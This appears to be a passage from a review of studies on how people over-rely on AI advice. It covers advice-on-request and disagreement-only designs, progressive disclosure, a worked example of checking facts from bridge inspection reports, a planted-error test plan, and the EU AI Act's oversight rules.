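People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64), though they didn't find the task more difficult. Participants who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Users voting on the design could therefore choose one that leads them to miss more of the AI's errors.

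Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, but the results only weakly support giving these people a different design from everyone else. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy on the whole decision rose from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to 6% for everyone else. But the two groups gained nearly equally in choosing which ingredient to remove, rising from 8% to 29% for those who enjoy effortful thinking and from 9% to 26% for the rest.

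People can still give up a right answer after seeing AI advice, even if they answer alone first. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people answer 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes before they saw the AI's suggestion. On questions the AI got wrong, people abandoned a right initial answer 94 of the 203 times they had one (46%).

### Advice on request, or only after a disagreement

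Some designs withhold the AI's advice unless people ask for it or seem to need it. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments where people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was a real face-recognition model that was correct on 92.5% of the pairs.

In an experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer automatically for half the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the other half. They pressed the key for only 26.5% of the pairs that required it. When they had to ask for the answer, they did slightly worse if the AI was right (p = 0.049) and slightly better if it was wrong, though the second difference was not significant. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed or selective advice can reduce over-reliance but also leads people to use correct advice less.

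Another of their experiments, with 86 people, shows why it matters which errors researchers count. Participants first answered alone and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. They then kept their own answer in 84% of the cases where the AI was wrong, but also in 41% of the cases where it was right. The share of all decisions in which people saw wrong advice and accepted it fell from 2.12% to 0.9%.

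However, in another 1.92% of decisions, the person had already made the same mistake as the AI, so no advice appeared to prompt a second look. Including these, people's final answers matched a wrong AI answer in 2.82% of decisions. Dividing by 7.5%, the share of pairs the AI got wrong, gives the over-reliance rates below.

| | AI's answer always visible | AI's answer shown only after disagreement |
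|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 28% | 38% |
| Overall accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

By this count, the design increased over-reliance and also helped people use correct advice, the opposite of the paper's general conclusion. Some of the increase may have come from the disagreement itself. People who had been right switched to the AI's wrong answer in about 16% of disagreements, perhaps because seeing a message only when the AI disagreed made them doubt their own answer.

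The difference in overall accuracy was not significant, and each person judged only about three wrong AI answers per condition. Still, the result is a reason for caution about any tool that treats agreement between a person and an AI as confirmation, because such a tool can catch a mistake only when the two disagree.

### Visible, one click away or behind a link

Progressive disclosure means showing a short version first and letting people open the details if they want. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* recommends it for people who are tired or short of time. The recommendation draws on interviews and observations, including a note that users often read only the first sentence of a long text. These findings explain why the design is attractive, but they aren't evidence that it helps people catch more errors.

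The remaining experiment by Kokje and colleagues is a direct test. All 77 participants saw the AI's answer with every pair of faces. In one condition they also saw a score for how similar the faces were, and in the other they had to press a key to see it. Requiring a key press made no significant difference to accuracy, whether the AI was right or wrong.

People opened the score on 12.0% of the pairs the AI got right and 19.9% of those it got wrong, so they seem to have asked for detail partly when they had reason to doubt the answer. They also agreed with the AI less often when they opened the score. But the score may not have caused this, because people who already had doubts were more likely to open it.

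Based on these figures, if the one fact that exposed the error had been hidden, people would have missed it on about 80% of the wrong answers. This is the main risk of progressive disclosure, so material that could prove an answer wrong should be visible from the start, while supporting detail can go behind a button.

The effort needed to reach the material probably matters too. People opened the evidence much more often in Warren and colleagues' experiment, where it was behind buttons on the same screen, than in the experiment with the fictional AI Theta, where it was behind links to outside web pages. The tasks and the ways of counting differed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the links. A fair test would present the same passage directly on the screen, behind a button, or behind a link, and compare how many errors people caught.

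Keeping everything visible isn't a good solution either, because readers may miss the useful passage among the others. Hiding optional reasoning may do little harm, since Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between showing it immediately and showing it on request.

### An example: checking facts from long reports

Suppose a reviewer at a transport agency checks facts that an AI has extracted from 80-page bridge inspection reports. For one bridge, the AI gives a load limit of 40 tonnes. A table on page 12 lists 40 tonnes, but page 47 lowers the limit to 18 tonnes until engineers replace the bearings. The AI's answer is dangerously wrong, even though a genuine quotation from the report supports it.

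The first screen should show:

- the question and the AI's answer ("Current load limit: 40 tonnes")
- the table row on page 12, with a few lines around it
- any passage that gives a different limit, here the one on page 47
- a sentence of background if the reviewer may need it, such as "A temporary limit replaces the permanent one".

To find page 47, the software has to search for the question's subject, with terms such as "load limit" and "weight restriction", because a search for "40 tonnes" would mostly turn up more support for the wrong answer. The software will sometimes miss a conflicting passage, so the screen should list the search terms and never state that no conflict exists. Highlighting the key sentences might save the reviewer time, but in Goyal and colleagues' experiment it didn't measurably help people catch errors.

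The AI's explanation should be hidden at first, because even a true explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. For example, the AI might correctly state that the figure comes from the main specification table. A reviewer who wants to know where a strange value came from can click to open the explanation. Another click should open the report at the right page, beside the answer, so that the reviewer doesn't have to download and search a file.

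For some facts, passages aren't enough and the tool should send the reviewer to the full text:

- The passages conflict and don't make clear which one applies, or the software found no passage at all.
- The answer claims that something is absent, such as "no cracks found". One passage can disprove this, but a few passages can't establish it.
- The answer combines facts from different places, such as a list of all urgent repairs. Irons and colleagues found that people judged answers of this kind better with the full article than with an explanation.
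- A mistake could seriously harm someone, as a wrong load limit could.

For load limits, the tool could also hide the AI's value until the reviewer has entered one from the report. This would stop the reviewer from anchoring on 40 tonnes. But a reviewer who stops reading at page 12 will also enter 40, so the tool shouldn't mark the fact as verified just because the two values match. It should still prompt the reviewer to look for later restrictions.

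Making the reviewer decide first on every fact would be a mistake. De Jong warns that people may learn to respond to a repeated prompt without thinking, as they do with frequent security warnings. Employers who measure staff by speed may also remove the step or choose a competing product without it. Requiring the step only for the few facts where an error would be serious makes it easier to justify, and reviewers are less likely to respond without thinking.

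### Testing the design with planted errors

The agency can't tell from ordinary use how many errors its reviewers miss, so it needs a set of facts whose correct values are known. Two experienced inspectors could check a sample against the full reports, and the testers could then replace some of the correct values with wrong ones.

The planted errors should resemble mistakes the AI makes, such as an outdated limit, a figure from a neighbouring bridge or a repair missing from a list. Random typing errors would be easier to spot and make the design look better than it is. The test must also run on a copy of the data, so no planted load limit reaches anyone who might use it.

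The agency would then randomly assign reviewers to the new display or the existing one, which might show the AI's value, its explanation and a link to the report. Both groups should check the same facts. As in their normal work, reviewers should know that the set contains errors, but not how many or where.

How many reviewers would this take? Suppose the agency wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error-catch rate from 50% to 65%. The formula used earlier for Goyal and colleagues' experiment gives the number of judgments of wrong facts needed for each display:

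n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 167

If each reviewer sees ten planted errors and the judgments of any one reviewer have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the number of judgments needed for each display grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 317, which requires 32 reviewers. If 5% of facts contain errors, each reviewer would have to check 200 facts to see ten errors.

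A small agency may not have 64 reviewers. It could plant errors more often so that it needs fewer reviewers, but people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so the test might overestimate how many they catch in daily work. Usually, a better way to reduce the number of reviewers would be to have each one use both displays, on different reports and in random order.

Reviewers should do the work over several normal-length sessions. Zhang and colleagues warn that a long series of decisions may make people complacent, so a single long session could make either display look worse than it would be in practice. The agency should also compare early and late judgments within each session, in case the new display works well only before reviewers tire.

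The table shows invented results for such a test.

| | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Error-catch rate | 50% | 66% |
| Right facts accepted | 97% | 95% |
| Seconds per fact | 25 | 34 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 48 | 52 |
| Confidence when correct (1 to 5) | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Confidence when mistaken (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 3.6 |

Per 1,000 facts, of which 50 are wrong, the new display would catch eight more errors. Reviewers would also reject 19 more correct facts and spend another two and a half hours checking. If looking up each wrongly rejected fact takes five minutes, that adds about an hour and a half. Each extra error caught would therefore take roughly half an hour of work. That is worthwhile for load limits but may not be for the colour of the railings, so the agency could use the new display only for the facts that matter most.

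The workload score is slightly higher with the new display, which is acceptable because reviewers catch more errors. Their confidence ratings are also a better guide to which facts a colleague should check again. With the existing display, reviewers are almost as sure of their mistakes as of their correct judgments.

The agency should also report the results separately for each kind of error. People using a display could catch nearly every outdated number and still miss most of the repairs left off a list, and the average would hide this. In that case, the remedy would be to check more of the lists against the full text. The agency should run a smaller version of the test after each major update to the AI, because a new model may make different mistakes.

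### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk AI systems, to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to include clear and relevant instructions. Article 14 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its capacities and limitations and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely or over-rely on its output automatically. A 2026 amendment postponed these rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues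 that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Providing information doesn't show that oversight works, because reviewers can have clear instructions, know about automation bias and still accept most of a system's wrong answers.
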